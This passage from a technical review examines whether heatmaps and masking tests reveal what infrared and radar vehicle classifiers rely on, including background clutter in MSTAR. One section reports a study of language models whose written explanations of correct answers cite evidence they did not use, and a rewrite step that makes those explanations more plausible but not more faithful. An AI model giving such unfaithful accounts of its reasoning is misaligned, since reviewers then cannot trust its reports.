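A controlled experiment could distinguish between these explanations. One operator would edit the vehicles using the maps, and another would make the same number of edits knowing only which classes the classifier confused. A third could work from maps deliberately swapped between vehicles. Mital and colleagues report no control with unguided edits. They compared their method with two training techniques that give difficult examples more weight, which scored 94.5% and 94.4%. These results suggest that extra attention to hard cases was not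 enough to produce the gain, but they do not show that the maps were necessary.

The other results are mixed. The ZSU-23-4 change raised the scores of the two larger networks by only 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points, and the largest network scored lower with both changes than with the SUV change alone. Mital and colleagues had derived the changes from the smallest network and reasonably expected the best changes to differ between networks, so a map made for one network may be a poor guide to another. The scores are averages over a few training runs, reported without their spread, so the smallest gains could be noise. The maps and the final scores both came from test images, so part of the gain may be specific to those images.

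It is unclear which feature the maps identified. The main text describes the feature shared by the SUV and the BTR-70 as a hot bonnet and a hot exhaust, but the supplement describes the same highlighted patches as the area around the wheel arches. In the ZSU-23-4 experiment, errors also fell when the detector saw the side of the vehicle that the researchers had not changed. The researchers suggest that the network's higher-level features had shifted. The change therefore reduced errors, but perhaps not only through the feature that the map highlighted.

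Hot parts may attract attribution simply because they are bright. *Feature salience* describes an experiment in which researchers darkened or lightened whole photographs of vehicles and measured how much attribution went to lightness rather than hue and saturation. Lightness received a larger share in lighter images with every method except deconvolution, whether or not it had helped distinguish the classes. If infrared maps behave the same way, they would highlight the engine even when a network relied on the hull's outline. The effect may be weaker in Mital's maps, because their masks filled hidden areas with samples from other images, whereas *Feature salience* used zeros for SHAP.

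### Inside and outside the bounding box

The maps that guided the changes scored only pixels inside the bounding box around the vehicle. This makes sense for comparing an SUV's bonnet with its rear, but the maps could not show whether the network relied on anything outside the box. If the detector had recognised the BTR-70 by a warm strip of sand behind it, the map would still have shown only parts of the BTR-70.

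In a separate calculation over the whole image, Mital and colleagues averaged the SHAP values of 100 correctly classified test images. They found that 39% fell inside the box when the detector was trained on real images alone, and 54% after they added the initial synthetic images. The detector also misclassified background as a vehicle much less often, which fits their interpretation that it now relied more on the vehicles.

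These percentages do not show how much the detector used the desert. The share inside the box has to be compared with the size of the box. If the box covers 5% of the image, for example, 39% is a strong concentration on the vehicle. Even after the improvement, 46% of the attribution fell outside the box, which could reflect dust or exhaust heat, the contrast between vehicle and ground, a spurious feature of the site, or noise in the SHAP estimates.

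The rise to 54% is nevertheless the more useful result, because a map of the whole image can at least give a reviewer reason to check whether the network relies on the background. The detection score cannot indicate this here, because the test images show much the same desert as the training images.

### Comparing methods on other infrared detectors

Whole-image maps have their own problems in infrared. In *A Comparison of Deep Saliency Map Generators on Multispectral Data*, Bayer, Münch and Arens (2021) trained detectors on day and night scenes from four cameras around a university, with objects including people, cars and bicycles. They compared Grad-CAM and RISE with SIDU, which uses the network's feature maps as masks and measures how much each one changes the output.

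The deletion test removes pixels from highest to lowest attribution and averages the detector's confidence along the way. A low score is good because it means confidence fell early. The insertion test adds sharp pixels to a blurred image in the same order, and a high score is good.

| Method | Visible: deletion | Visible: insertion | Mid-wave infrared: deletion | Mid-wave infrared: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
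| Grad-CAM | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| RISE | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| SIDU | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

Comparisons across the two sensors are risky because a detector that starts out more confident tends to score higher on both tests. Within mid-wave infrared, though, Grad-CAM was clearly the worst, since the detector stayed confident for much longer when its top-ranked pixels were removed than with the other methods. Bayer and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps were often empty or almost empty because the method sets negative values to zero.

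SIDU scored best on both tests, but its maps were diffuse and seemed to highlight random areas. Bayer and colleagues considered RISE's maps the clearest, so a reviewer choosing by appearance would have picked RISE over SIDU. Computing time might decide the choice anyway, since Grad-CAM took 0.1 seconds per map, SIDU 8.5 and RISE 32.

Some infrared researchers use heatmaps to build a detector rather than to check one. *Bag-level Classification Network for Infrared Target Detection* (McCurley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) starts with images labelled only by whether they contain a target. It uses class activation maps, the family to which Grad-CAM belongs, to help choose features for deciding which pixels belong to the target. This saves much manual labelling, but if the original network relied on the background, its maps could pass that fault on to the new detector.

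### Correct answers and written explanations

Multimodal language models can describe an infrared image and explain their answers in words. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Heat*, tested whether those explanations referred to heat. They asked 11 general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, 680 multiple-choice questions about 499 infrared images. Each model had to choose an answer, explain it and list its evidence by object, image region and thermal cue.

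GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro then judged the explanations. An explanation failed if it gave no specific evidence or used colour or texture as evidence of heat. For questions explicitly about heat, it also failed if it gave no valid thermal evidence. On average across the models, 36.9% of correct answers had explanations that failed. This average weights all models equally, including weak models with few correct answers. When the correct answers from all models were pooled, about 33% had explanations that failed.

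The rate was much lower in the strongest models, at 4% for GPT-5.5, and it also varied with the type of question. Among correct answers, 49% of explanations failed for questions about the general scene and 13% for questions about thermal features. Two of the tested models also served as judges, which could have biased the results in their favour, although the judges' joint verdicts agreed well with a person's on a sample of 48 explanations.

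A heatmap is computed from the network's response to its input, while a written explanation is more output from the model. The model can cite a warm engine that did not affect its classification, or mention only the vehicle's shape when it relied on the engine. Huang and colleagues therefore describe their measure as a property of the output.

The proposed remedy uses other prompts to criticise the explanation and have it rewritten, without changing the answer. In a trial with four smaller models, this raised the share of correct answers with acceptable explanations from 87.5% to 93.9%. Because the answers did not change, the better explanations do not show that the models reached them in a better way. The rewritten explanations are more plausible, but there is no reason to think they are more faithful.

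In another test, which gives better evidence of what the models needed, the researchers replaced each infrared image with an artificial visible-light version made from it. Average accuracy fell only from 71.6% to 70.0%, but the score for thermal evidence in the explanations fell by almost half. The models could evidently answer most of the questions from shapes and layout. However, because the artificial images were made from infrared ones, they may have kept some thermal contrast.

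Failing to use thermal evidence would not always be a fault in a target recognition classifier. A classifier that identifies a tank by its outline is still relying on a feature of the tank, even if it ignores the engine's heat.

### Military vehicles in visible light

Drone and satellite photographs are easier to check by eye, and the review *Explainable AI for Earth Observation* (2023) notes that work on explaining target detection has mostly used optical images. Little of it tests the explanations on military vehicles. *Towards Trustworthy Defense AI* (Al-Omari, Alyousef and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for 12 classes of military asset in aerial imagery. The detector scores 92.3% on the measure that Mital used and processes 35 frames per second. It shows SHAP maps when a detection is high-risk or when the operator asks for one. The accuracy and speed are good, but they do not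 show whether an operator could rely on the maps.

*Pixel Ablation-CAM* (Samanta, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025), published in an Indian defence journal, introduces a heatmap method that switches off one position at a time in the last convolutional grid and records how far the class score falls. It demonstrates the method on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and not on a target recogniser.

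*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by the German sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, gives an invented example of how such maps might help. A submarine's software cannot classify a boat as military or civilian. Heatmaps for the two classes show that a harpoon has raised the military score, and the operator realises that it is a fishing boat. The example assumes that the heatmap is faithful, and the misleading feature is on the boat, where a person would naturally look for it.

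The background of a photograph can help a classifier identify the object in it. *Noise or Signal* (2020) reports that networks trained only on the backgrounds of everyday photographs identified the main object's class about 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. It is harder to determine whether a heatmap reveals that a network has learned to use the background.

Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, using computer-generated images of 82 German traffic signs. In one version of the data, each sign appeared in its usual surroundings, urban or rural, so the background gave a clue to the class. In the other, the surroundings were random. They trained three networks on each version and measured how much of the positive attribution fell on the sign. The table shows the results for signs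 seen from the front.

| Network | Kernel SHAP, random background | Kernel SHAP, usual background | Grad-CAM, random background | Grad-CAM, usual background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 65.9% | 63.3% | 54.7% | 58.7% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 63.7% | 61.9% | 81.5% | 68.7% |
| ResNet50 | 74.2% | 73.1% | 91.9% | 90.4% |

The share of Kernel SHAP attribution on the sign changed in the expected direction for all three networks, but by less than three percentage points. With Grad-CAM, it changed in the wrong direction for ConvNeXt-Small. The differences between networks were far larger. Grad-CAM placed more attribution on the sign for ConvNeXt-Tiny trained on informative backgrounds than for ConvNeXt-Small trained on random ones. A reviewer could not tell from one network's percentage which kind of data it had been trained on.

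The small differences may be less certain than they look. Sielemann and colleagues calculated narrow error margins from 16,400 test images, but they reflect variation between images. The attribution results appear to come from one training run per network and dataset, so another run might have produced different percentages.

Background attribution also rose for a legitimate reason, because a network has to separate a sign from its surroundings to determine whether it is round or triangular. When Sielemann and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-Small only on triangular signs, so that the outline no longer helped, the share of attribution falling on those signs rose from 58% to 66%. That increase is about twice the largest effect of informative backgrounds they found with Kernel SHAP, which was 3.5 percentage points, also on triangular signs. A tank classifier might likewise use the ground next to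 the hull to find its outline.

Networks trained on signs in their usual surroundings were consistently slightly more accurate than the others when the test signs also had their usual surroundings. Moving the test signs to random surroundings lowered these networks' accuracy by at most about 0.1 percentage points, and it stayed above 99%. The background had only two main types for 82 classes and the signs were easy to read, so the background was of little use for classification. A distant vehicle in infrared is much harder to recognise, and a patch of desert that appears in only one vehicle's videos could identify the class outright. In that case, the same share of background attribution could accompany a far larger loss of accuracy at a new site.

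## Testing radar classifiers by removing the vehicle or the background

A more direct way to test whether a radar classifier uses the ground is to remove either the ground or the vehicle from the chips and count how many the network still identifies. This region-removal test needs no heatmap, and its result is an ordinary accuracy figure.

Researchers have known for about twenty years that MSTAR's backgrounds reveal the class. As Shaya recounts, Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004 and Schumacher and Schiller in 2005 found that several recognition methods reached high scores by using clutter shared by the training and test images. They warned against expecting such scores in real conditions. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it correctly classified more than 40% of the chips, against 10% by chance. *Dual Contrastive Learning Model Based Background Debiasing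 in SAR ATR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites accuracy above 99% for a traditional classifier that used only clutter. The two figures are hard to compare because they come from different classifiers, but both are far above chance.

### Blanking regions for a trained network

A class may be easy to guess from the grass even if a network trained on complete chips ignores the grass. To test what such a network uses, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, trained AlexNet on complete MSTAR chips and altered only the test chips. They used the SARbake masks to black out the target, the shadow, the clutter or any two of these. The table gives the percentage of chips that the network still identified.

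| Vehicle | Full chip | Clutter hidden | Target hidden | Shadow hidden | Clutter only | Target only | Shadow only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1 | 97 | 4 | 5 | 97 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| BMP2 | 96 | 11 | 29 | 60 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| BRDM2 | 99 | 9 | 88 | 13 | 37 | 3 | 3 |
| BTR60 | 97 | 23 | 5 | 44 | 2 | 30 | 2 |
| BTR70 | 100 | 5 | 29 | 98 | 70 | 6 | 2 |
| D7 | 100 | 87 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 88 | 80 |
| T62 | 99 | 18 | 1 | 60 | 0 | 26 | 8 |
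| T72 | 97 | 17 | 0 | 94 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| ZIL | 97 | 34 | 97 | 74 | 97 | 36 | 48 |
| ZSU | 99 | 99 | 4 | 72 | 4 | 99 | 4 |
| All | 98 | 33 | 27 | 65 | 23 | 34 | 16 |

Hiding the background clutter lowered accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as much as hiding the vehicle did. The network relied on the background most clearly for the BTR70 carrier, with 70% accuracy on clutter alone and 6% on the vehicle alone. The ZSU anti-aircraft vehicle showed the opposite pattern, with 99% on the vehicle alone and 4% on clutter alone. Testing only the ZSU would therefore wrongly suggest that the network does not use the background.

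The network seems to rely on the ground even more for the ZIL truck than for the BTR70, since it identified 97% of ZIL chips from clutter alone. But Belloni and colleagues caution that it may choose the ZIL whenever it is uncertain. A network that labeled every vehicle-free chip "ZIL" would score 100% on the ZIL and 0% on the other nine classes. Excluding the ZIL lowers the clutter-only average from 23% to about 14%, and excluding the BTR70 as well lowers it to under 8%, which is below chance.

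The same caution may apply to the D7 bulldozer, which the network classified correctly 80% of the time from its shadow alone. Belloni and colleagues take this as a sign that the network used the shadow. However, a chip showing only a dark shadow on a black background is almost entirely black, and the network may have classified many such chips as D7. The published table contains only correct classifications. A table of the errors would show whether the network also classified other vehicles' shadows as D7.

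Black fill causes a more general problem because it can produce images unlike any the network was trained on. The network identified 88% of D7 chips from the vehicle alone, but only 15% when the surrounding grass was also visible and just the shadow was removed. No radar could record a tall bulldozer on grass without a shadow, so the network had never been trained on such an image. Similarly, the drop to 33% without clutter could mean that the network relied on the grass, or that it performed poorly on vehicles surrounded by black. Belloni and colleagues suggest filling hidden regions with values that resemble clutter instead. They also note that hiding the shadow may have had less effect than hiding the other regions because the shadow was already dark.

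In a second experiment, they rotated and centred the vehicles so that all the chips lined up, and trained a network on these aligned chips. They then moved a black square, 11 pixels wide, across the chips, as in the occlusion method, but recorded the percentage of a whole class that the network still identified. For two carriers, the BTR70 and the BRDM2, covering the ground lowered this percentage more than covering the vehicle did. In these two cases, a heatmap would have correctly shown a reviewer that the network relied on the ground.

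The ZIL's map, by contrast, showed no important area. Besides the possibility that ZIL was the network's default guess, Belloni and colleagues suggest that the network could use several features, so hiding one made no difference. The square used to hide parts of the image covers less than 1% of a chip, so if the network recognised the truck by the grass, plenty of grass always remained visible.

### Dividing the accuracy among three regions

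The Shapley formula can turn the last row of the table into one number for each region, but it also requires the accuracy on completely black chips, which the table lacks. A reasonable value is 10%, because a network assigns every black chip the same class, and with ten classes that is correct for roughly one chip in ten.

Each region's contribution depends on which regions are already visible when it appears. The table lists the gain in percentage points for every case.

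| Region appears | Weight | Target | Clutter | Shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3 | 24 | 13 | 6 |
| Second, after the target | 1/6 | – | 31 | −1 |
| Second, after the clutter | 1/6 | 42 | – | 4 |
| Second, after the shadow | 1/6 | 17 | 11 | – |
| Last | 1/3 | 71 | 65 | 33 |
| Shapley value | | 41.5 | 33.0 | 13.5 |

For clutter, the calculation in full is

$$\frac{23-10}{3}+\frac{65-34}{6}+\frac{27-16}{6}+\frac{98-33}{3} = 33.0$$

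The three values add up to 88 percentage points, the difference between 98% and 10%. The target accounts for 47% of this total, clutter for 38% and the shadow for 15%.

Clutter adds 13 points when it appears first and 65 when it appears last. Some of this difference may come from features that the network uses together, such as the contrast between the vehicle and the grass. Adding the last region also turns a chip with a black hole into a normal chip, which would help the network whatever that region contained. Clutter's share does not depend much on the order. It would be 30% if only the first row counted and 38% if only the last row did.

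The values behind the average vary widely between classes. For the BTR70, the same calculation gives clutter 75 points, the target 31 and the shadow −6, assuming that the network does not classify a black chip as a BTR70.

### Clutter's share in eight networks

Li and colleagues divided the credit among the same three regions for eight networks. They used the score for the correct class instead of accuracy, filled missing regions with noise instead of black, and averaged the results of five repetitions.

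| Network | Parameters | Target | Clutter | Shadow | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 0.3 million | 45% | 36% | 20% | 95.7% |
| AM-CNN | 2.6 million | 53% | 27% | 20% | 97.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.0 million | 41% | 31% | 28% | 92.8% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.5 million | 38% | 33% | 29% | 93.1% |
| MVGGNet | 16.8 million | 33% | 34% | 33% | 95.8% |
| ResNet34 | 21.3 million | 35% | 39% | 26% | 95.8% |
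| ResNet50 | 23.5 million | 36% | 38% | 26% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27.8 million | 27% | 50% | 23% | 98.2% |

The 38% calculated from Belloni's averages lies within this range, although the two calculations measure different quantities. In four of the eight networks, clutter got more credit than the vehicle. Larger networks tended to rely more on clutter, but the three largest also started from weights learned on photographs, so size may not be the reason.

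In A-ConvNet, clutter's share rose early in training. Li and colleagues interpret this as the network first learning background differences, an easy way to reduce its errors.

They also investigated which property of the grass gave the class away. One candidate was the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the average brightness of the vehicle, $\bar m_{\text{target}}$, with that of the ground, $\bar m_{\text{clutter}}$:

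$$\text{SCR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\bar m_{\text{target}}}{\bar m_{\text{clutter}}}$$

This ratio differed between classes in MSTAR, and the differences were much the same in the training and test sets. To remove them, Li and colleagues drew a new ratio $\text{SCR}'$ for each chip at random, for example between 11 and 14 decibels, and multiplied every clutter pixel by

$$\alpha = 10^{(\text{SCR}-\text{SCR}')/20}$$

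If the vehicle's average brightness is 120 and the ground's is 30, the ratio is about 12 decibels. Multiplying the clutter by 0.8 lowers the ground's average to 24 and raises the ratio to about 14 decibels, without changing the vehicle.

Randomising the ratios reduced clutter's share, so relative brightness was one of the spurious features, but the larger networks still relied on clutter. Multiplying all the clutter pixels by one number preserves the pattern of light and dark, and Li and colleagues conclude that these networks had also memorised the texture of the ground.

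A ratio between vehicle and ground would be difficult to find with a heatmap because the ratio has no location of its own. An attribution method could reasonably highlight the vehicle, the ground or both.

### Retraining on partial chips

Blanking regions of the test chips tests what a trained network depends on, but the altered chips are unlike any it was trained on. Researchers can avoid this problem by removing the same region from the training and test chips and training a new network on what remains. The new network's accuracy indicates how much class information the visible region contains, but not how much of that information the original network used.

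Shaya retrained networks in this way, mainly ConvNeXt-Small, and averaged every result over three training runs. In the background-only test on MSTAR, Shaya set the central 96 by 96 pixels of each chip to zero, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still identified 73.3% of the chips.

Shaya repeated the tests on ATRNet-STAR, a dataset built partly to avoid MSTAR's background problem, and with a second network, SARATR-X. Its developers had pre-trained it to predict hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. The "new scenes" rows below use ATRNet-STAR's official split, which has sandstone and bare soil scenes for training, and factory, city and woodland scenes for testing.

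| Test | Network | Full chip | Background only | Vehicle only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | ConvNeXt-Small | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| MSTAR | SARATR-X | 99.1% | 79.2% | not reported | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ConvNeXt-Small | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | SARATR-X | 91.3% | 67.5% | not reported | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | ConvNeXt-Small | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |
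| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | SARATR-X | 16.8% | 6.0% | 26.1% | 2.5% |

These results do not conflict with the 23% that Belloni and colleagues found for clutter alone. Their network was trained on complete chips and then tested on chips with the vehicle cut out. Shaya's was trained only on clutter, so it learned to classify from clutter much more accurately.

The vehicle-only network reached 98.5% and the background-only network 73.3%, so most chips contain enough information in either region alone. A normal MSTAR classifier, trained on complete chips, could use either or both, so the 73.3% does not show how much of its accuracy comes from the background. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) shows that a network may use the background even when the vehicle would be enough. After training on MSTAR chips with class-linked speckle added to the background, its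 classifier scored 99.86% on test chips with such speckle and 82.18% on the original ones.

The "vehicle only" images also include background. Shaya kept a square of 80 by 80 pixels around each ATRNet-STAR vehicle, but the median bounding box is 45 by 45, so about two-thirds of a typical square is ground or shadow. The MSTAR square is 64 pixels wide and also contains a lot of grass. Heiligers and Huizing's study provides better evidence that the vehicle is sufficient. According to Shaya, masks that followed the vehicle's outline in that study still gave 97.2%.

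The ATRNet-STAR figure for background alone needs a different caution. Its same-scene test splits the chips randomly between training and testing, and Shaya points out that chips of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. A network could therefore score well by recognising the exact patch of ground where a vehicle stood. Recognising only the type of scene would help little, because the two scenes that lack most of the vehicle types supply less than a tenth of the chips.

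SARATR-X beat ConvNeXt-Small by four to six points on background alone, though their accuracy on full chips was nearly equal. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X, which was pre-trained on radar images, relies more on the background. The experiment shows only that it can extract more class information from the background when the vehicle is removed. Shaya suggests that predicting hidden parts of radar images may have taught it a lot about terrain texture, but has not tested this. The result is at least a reason not to assume that pre-training on radar images keeps a network from relying on the background.

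### What the mask can give away

A mask that follows a vehicle's outline leaves a hole in the vehicle's shape. A network retrained on such chips could learn to tell a long truck from a short carrier by the hole, and its score would then overstate how much the background helps identify the vehicle. Belloni's network had less opportunity to use the hole because it had never trained on chips with holes, although its clutter-only chips still contained a black silhouette of the vehicle and its shadow.

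Shaya masked a square of the same size in every chip, so a network could not infer the vehicle's dimensions from the mask. The mask is always in the middle of MSTAR chips, but in ATRNet-STAR it follows vehicles that sit off-centre, so its position could be linked to the class. To test this, Shaya trained a network on the masks alone, without the radar images. It reached 5.2% accuracy, against 2.5% by chance. The mask's position therefore helps slightly to identify the class, but far too little to explain the 63.3% accuracy with the vehicles hidden.

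Contrast adjustment is a less obvious leak. Software often stretches each chip's brightness values to fill a fixed range. If it does this before hiding the vehicle, a very bright vehicle will leave the visible grass darker than a dim one would, so the grass will contain information about the vehicle. Shaya prevented this by calculating the adjustment from the visible pixels only.

### Echoes that fall outside the vehicle

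Some of what a mask labels as clutter is related to the vehicle. Belloni and colleagues point out that a radar signal can bounce more than once before it returns, for example between the hull and the ground. These multipath echoes take a longer route, so they appear farther from the radar than the surface that produced them, sometimes over the grass. They contain information about the height of the vehicle's parts. A network that used them would be recognising the vehicle, so a reviewer would be wrong to reject it for relying on the background.

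If such echoes explained the background-only results, accuracy should fall as the hole gets bigger. ConvNeXt-Small's accuracy hardly fell, from 74.9% with a 64-pixel hole to 73.3% with a 96-pixel one. MSTAR vehicles measure roughly 40 by 40 pixels, so the larger hole also removes a wide margin of ground around them. The accuracy of a small network that Shaya trained from scratch fell more, from 75.6% with a 48-pixel hole to 61.8% with a 96-pixel hole and 39.9% with a 112-pixel one. That could be a sign of multipath, but the 112-pixel hole leaves a frame only eight pixels wide, less than a quarter of the chip, so the network had little ground to learn from.

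Shadows could also reach into the frame. At a depression angle of 15 degrees, a vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a shadow about nine metres long. At MSTAR's resolution of 0.3 metres, the shadow extends at least 30 pixels beyond the far side of the vehicle. The tips of some shadows may therefore lie outside a 96-pixel square. This makes Shaya's MSTAR result strong evidence that the surroundings reveal the class, but slightly weaker evidence that all of this information is spurious.

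A cleaner experiment would image the same patch of ground before the vehicle arrives. If a background-only network could still identify from that image the vehicle that later stood there, it could not be using the vehicle's echoes or shadow.

### Moving the vehicle to new ground

A spurious background feature should stop helping to identify vehicles when the ground changes. Shaya's background-only network identified 75.6% of held-out chips from the scenes it had trained on but only 6.9% in new scenes, barely more than the network that saw only the masks. This also weakens the multipath objection, because echoes from the vehicle should remain at least partly useful in new scenes. However, the ground affects those echoes too, so they might not transfer well. Even the vehicle-only network fell from 94.7% to 30.8%.

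The comparison between full and vehicle-only chips is more informative about ordinary classifiers. Removing the surroundings lowered accuracy on the training scenes from 96.8% to 94.7%, but raised it in new scenes from 22.8% to 30.8%, with gains in factory, city and woodland. The two networks differed only in whether their chips included the ground outside the square, so the full-chip network must have learned something from that ground that reduced its accuracy in new scenes.

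Hiding the surroundings recovered only eight of the 74 points lost in the move to new scenes. The ground still visible inside the square and changes in the vehicle's own echoes may each account for some of the rest. Shaya did not separate these causes.

Zhang and colleagues changed the background more selectively by cutting MSTAR vehicles out of their image chips and pasting them onto backgrounds from randomly chosen classes. They compared two networks with nearly the same scores on the ordinary test.

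| Network | Original chips | Swapped backgrounds | Background's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 96.16% | 54.36% | 35.3% |
| BDDCL | 96.24% | 94.35% | 16.0% |

The network trained with SimCLR, a standard method, lost 42 points, while the one trained with BDDCL, Zhang's modified version of SimCLR, lost two. Shaya reports that Geng and colleagues had found a similar drop in ordinary networks, to between 50% and 60%. SimCLR's Shapley share was about twice BDDCL's, but its loss was about 22 times as large, so the shares correctly indicated which network was more vulnerable but understated the difference.

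The swap test has two weaknesses. BDDCL was trained with pasted vehicles and SimCLR was not, so unnatural edges around the vehicle may have hurt SimCLR more. The software separated vehicles from the background by detecting unusually bright pixels, so it probably treated the shadows as background. In that case, each vehicle lost its own shadow and may have gained part of another vehicle's. Even so, a reviewer with only the two accuracy scores would have had no reason to prefer BDDCL.

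### Training networks to ignore the ground

SimCLR makes two altered copies of each chip and trains the network to give them similar representations and to give different chips different ones. Both copies show the same background, so the network can match them by the background alone. In BDDCL, Zhang and colleagues added two kinds of pairs for which matching backgrounds doesn't help: one vehicle on two different backgrounds, which the network must represent similarly, and different vehicles on the same background, which it must represent differently.

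*Feature Disentanglement Based on Dual-Mask-Guided Slot Attention for SAR ATR Across Backgrounds* (2025) presents FDSANet, a network that separates the vehicle from the ground internally. It sorts the features of a chip into four groups, guided by vehicle masks during training. It then makes a class activation map for each group and passes to the classifier only the groups whose maps are concentrated in the middle of the chip. The background's Shapley share was below 1%, compared with the 27% to 50% that Li and colleagues found for clutter in ordinary networks. Accuracy on the standard MSTAR test was 93.88%, about five points below the best networks.

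FDSANet thus relies on a heatmap to decide what counts as the vehicle, and on the vehicle being in the middle of the chip. This works for MSTAR, but the vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are off-centre. The new backgrounds in the tests were also just random noise with different average brightness, without the texture of real grass or sand, so the result is weak evidence of how the network would perform at another site.

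The evidence is weakest for the method in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023), which adds a second network that learns to strengthen some features and weaken others. The method raised the accuracy of four classifiers on the standard MSTAR test by 0.9 to 5.8 percentage points. But the ground in that test resembles the ground in the training set, so a higher score does not show that a classifier has stopped using the background. The second network also learns from the class labels alone, without a mask or swapped backgrounds to identify which features belong to the vehicle, so it could just as well strengthen a feature of the grass that predicts the class.

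Dong and colleagues argue that background features cannot help recognition, because their networks became less accurate as the visible area grew from the central 40 pixels to the full 128. Shaya found the opposite on MSTAR, with a slightly higher score for full chips than for vehicles alone. The extra ground may have made training harder for Dong's networks, but it does contain some class information, because background-only networks perform better than chance.

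### A spurious feature on the vehicle

Removing the background cannot reveal a spurious feature in the vehicle's own echoes. Shaya found such a feature in an experiment on depression angles. Thirty ATRNet-STAR classes had training chips at both 15 and 60 degrees, while the other ten had chips only at 15 degrees. All test chips were taken at 60 degrees.

The network correctly identified only 9.0% of the chips from those ten classes, compared with 22.4% when no class had training chips at 60 degrees. Adding 60-degree chips of other vehicles had therefore made the results for these ten worse. The network assigned 89.5% of their chips to one of the other thirty classes, compared with 75% for random guessing. Shaya attributes this to the network learning to treat the general appearance of a vehicle at 60 degrees as a sign that it belonged to those thirty. A perfectly faithful heatmap might then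 highlight the vehicle and give a reviewer no sign of the problem.

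## Whether heatmaps follow the network: randomisation and manipulation tests

A reviewer can learn about a network from a heatmap only if the heatmap depends on that network. Yet several popular attribution methods produce much the same heatmap for a trained network as for one with random weights. Researchers have also changed heatmaps drastically while the network's answers stayed the same.

### Scrambling the weights and the labels

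Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two randomisation tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces a network's weights with random numbers. They started with the layer nearest the output and worked back towards the input, making a new map at each step, until nothing the network had learned was left. In a variation, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. Their largest network was Inception v3, trained to classify ImageNet photographs, which they randomised in 17 steps. They also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

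The second test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" trained new networks on data with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. The networks memorised the training images, reaching more than 95% accuracy on them, but did no better than chance on new ones. If the labels of radar chips were shuffled in the same way, neither the hull nor the grass would have any real connection with the class, so a faithful map should look different from the map of a network trained on the correct labels.

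Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by eye and with several measures. Rank correlation measures how well two maps agree when their pixels are ordered by attribution, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. They calculated it both with and without the attributions' plus and minus signs. Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares two maps patch by patch in brightness, contrast and pattern. For comparison, they also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Its output therefore cannot explain a network, but it looked strikingly like some of the heatmaps.

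| Method | After scrambling the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into pieces |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes but still covers most of the digit |
| Input times gradient, integrated gradients | Signs change, outline of the object remains | Signs change, outline of the digit remains |

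The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which incorporates it, failed. The result for input times gradient and integrated gradients depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. When signs were kept, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The correlation stayed high when only absolute values were compared, and a person could still make out the bird in the photograph after several rounds of randomisation.

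Adebayo and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Nie and colleagues, who found that guided backpropagation and deconvolution partly reconstruct the input image. This weakens the Sandia suggestion to study radar shadows with deconvolution, since a shadow could appear in the heatmap just because it is in the image chip.

### Why bright echoes make a meaningless map look convincing

Input times gradient and integrated gradients with a black baseline favour bright pixels. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers in place of the gradient, the product still looked like the image. The effect was strongest for pictures with an empty background, such as white digits on black.

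A radar chip has a similar layout, with a few very bright points on much darker ground. Suppose a vehicle pixel has a brightness of 0.90, a grass pixel 0.30 and a shadow pixel 0.02, and that every gradient is a random number between −1 and 1. In absolute value, the vehicle pixel's attribution will exceed the grass pixel's five times out of six and the shadow pixel's 99% of the time. If the software then averages the map over blocks of 25 pixels, almost every block on the vehicle will outrank every block of grass. The heatmap would show a bright vehicle on a dark field even though the network had learned nothing.

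Multiplying by pixel brightness may account for part of the agreement in the Sandia study, where all nine methods highlighted the same bright point on a cargo truck. It cannot account for all of it, because the plain gradient does not include that multiplication. Heatmap methods designed for radar carry a greater risk of reflecting the image rather than the network, because they multiply the feature maps by the chip. Sun and colleagues value the resulting detail but report no randomisation test. Scrambling the network would probably leave much of that detail in place.

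Strong echoes can also dominate a map in a less direct way. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, consider a single unit in a newly scrambled layer. Some of its inputs are strong and the others weak, with the strong ones at least $K$ times as large. If the strong inputs together raise the unit's output, the probability that the weak ones together raise it even more is at most

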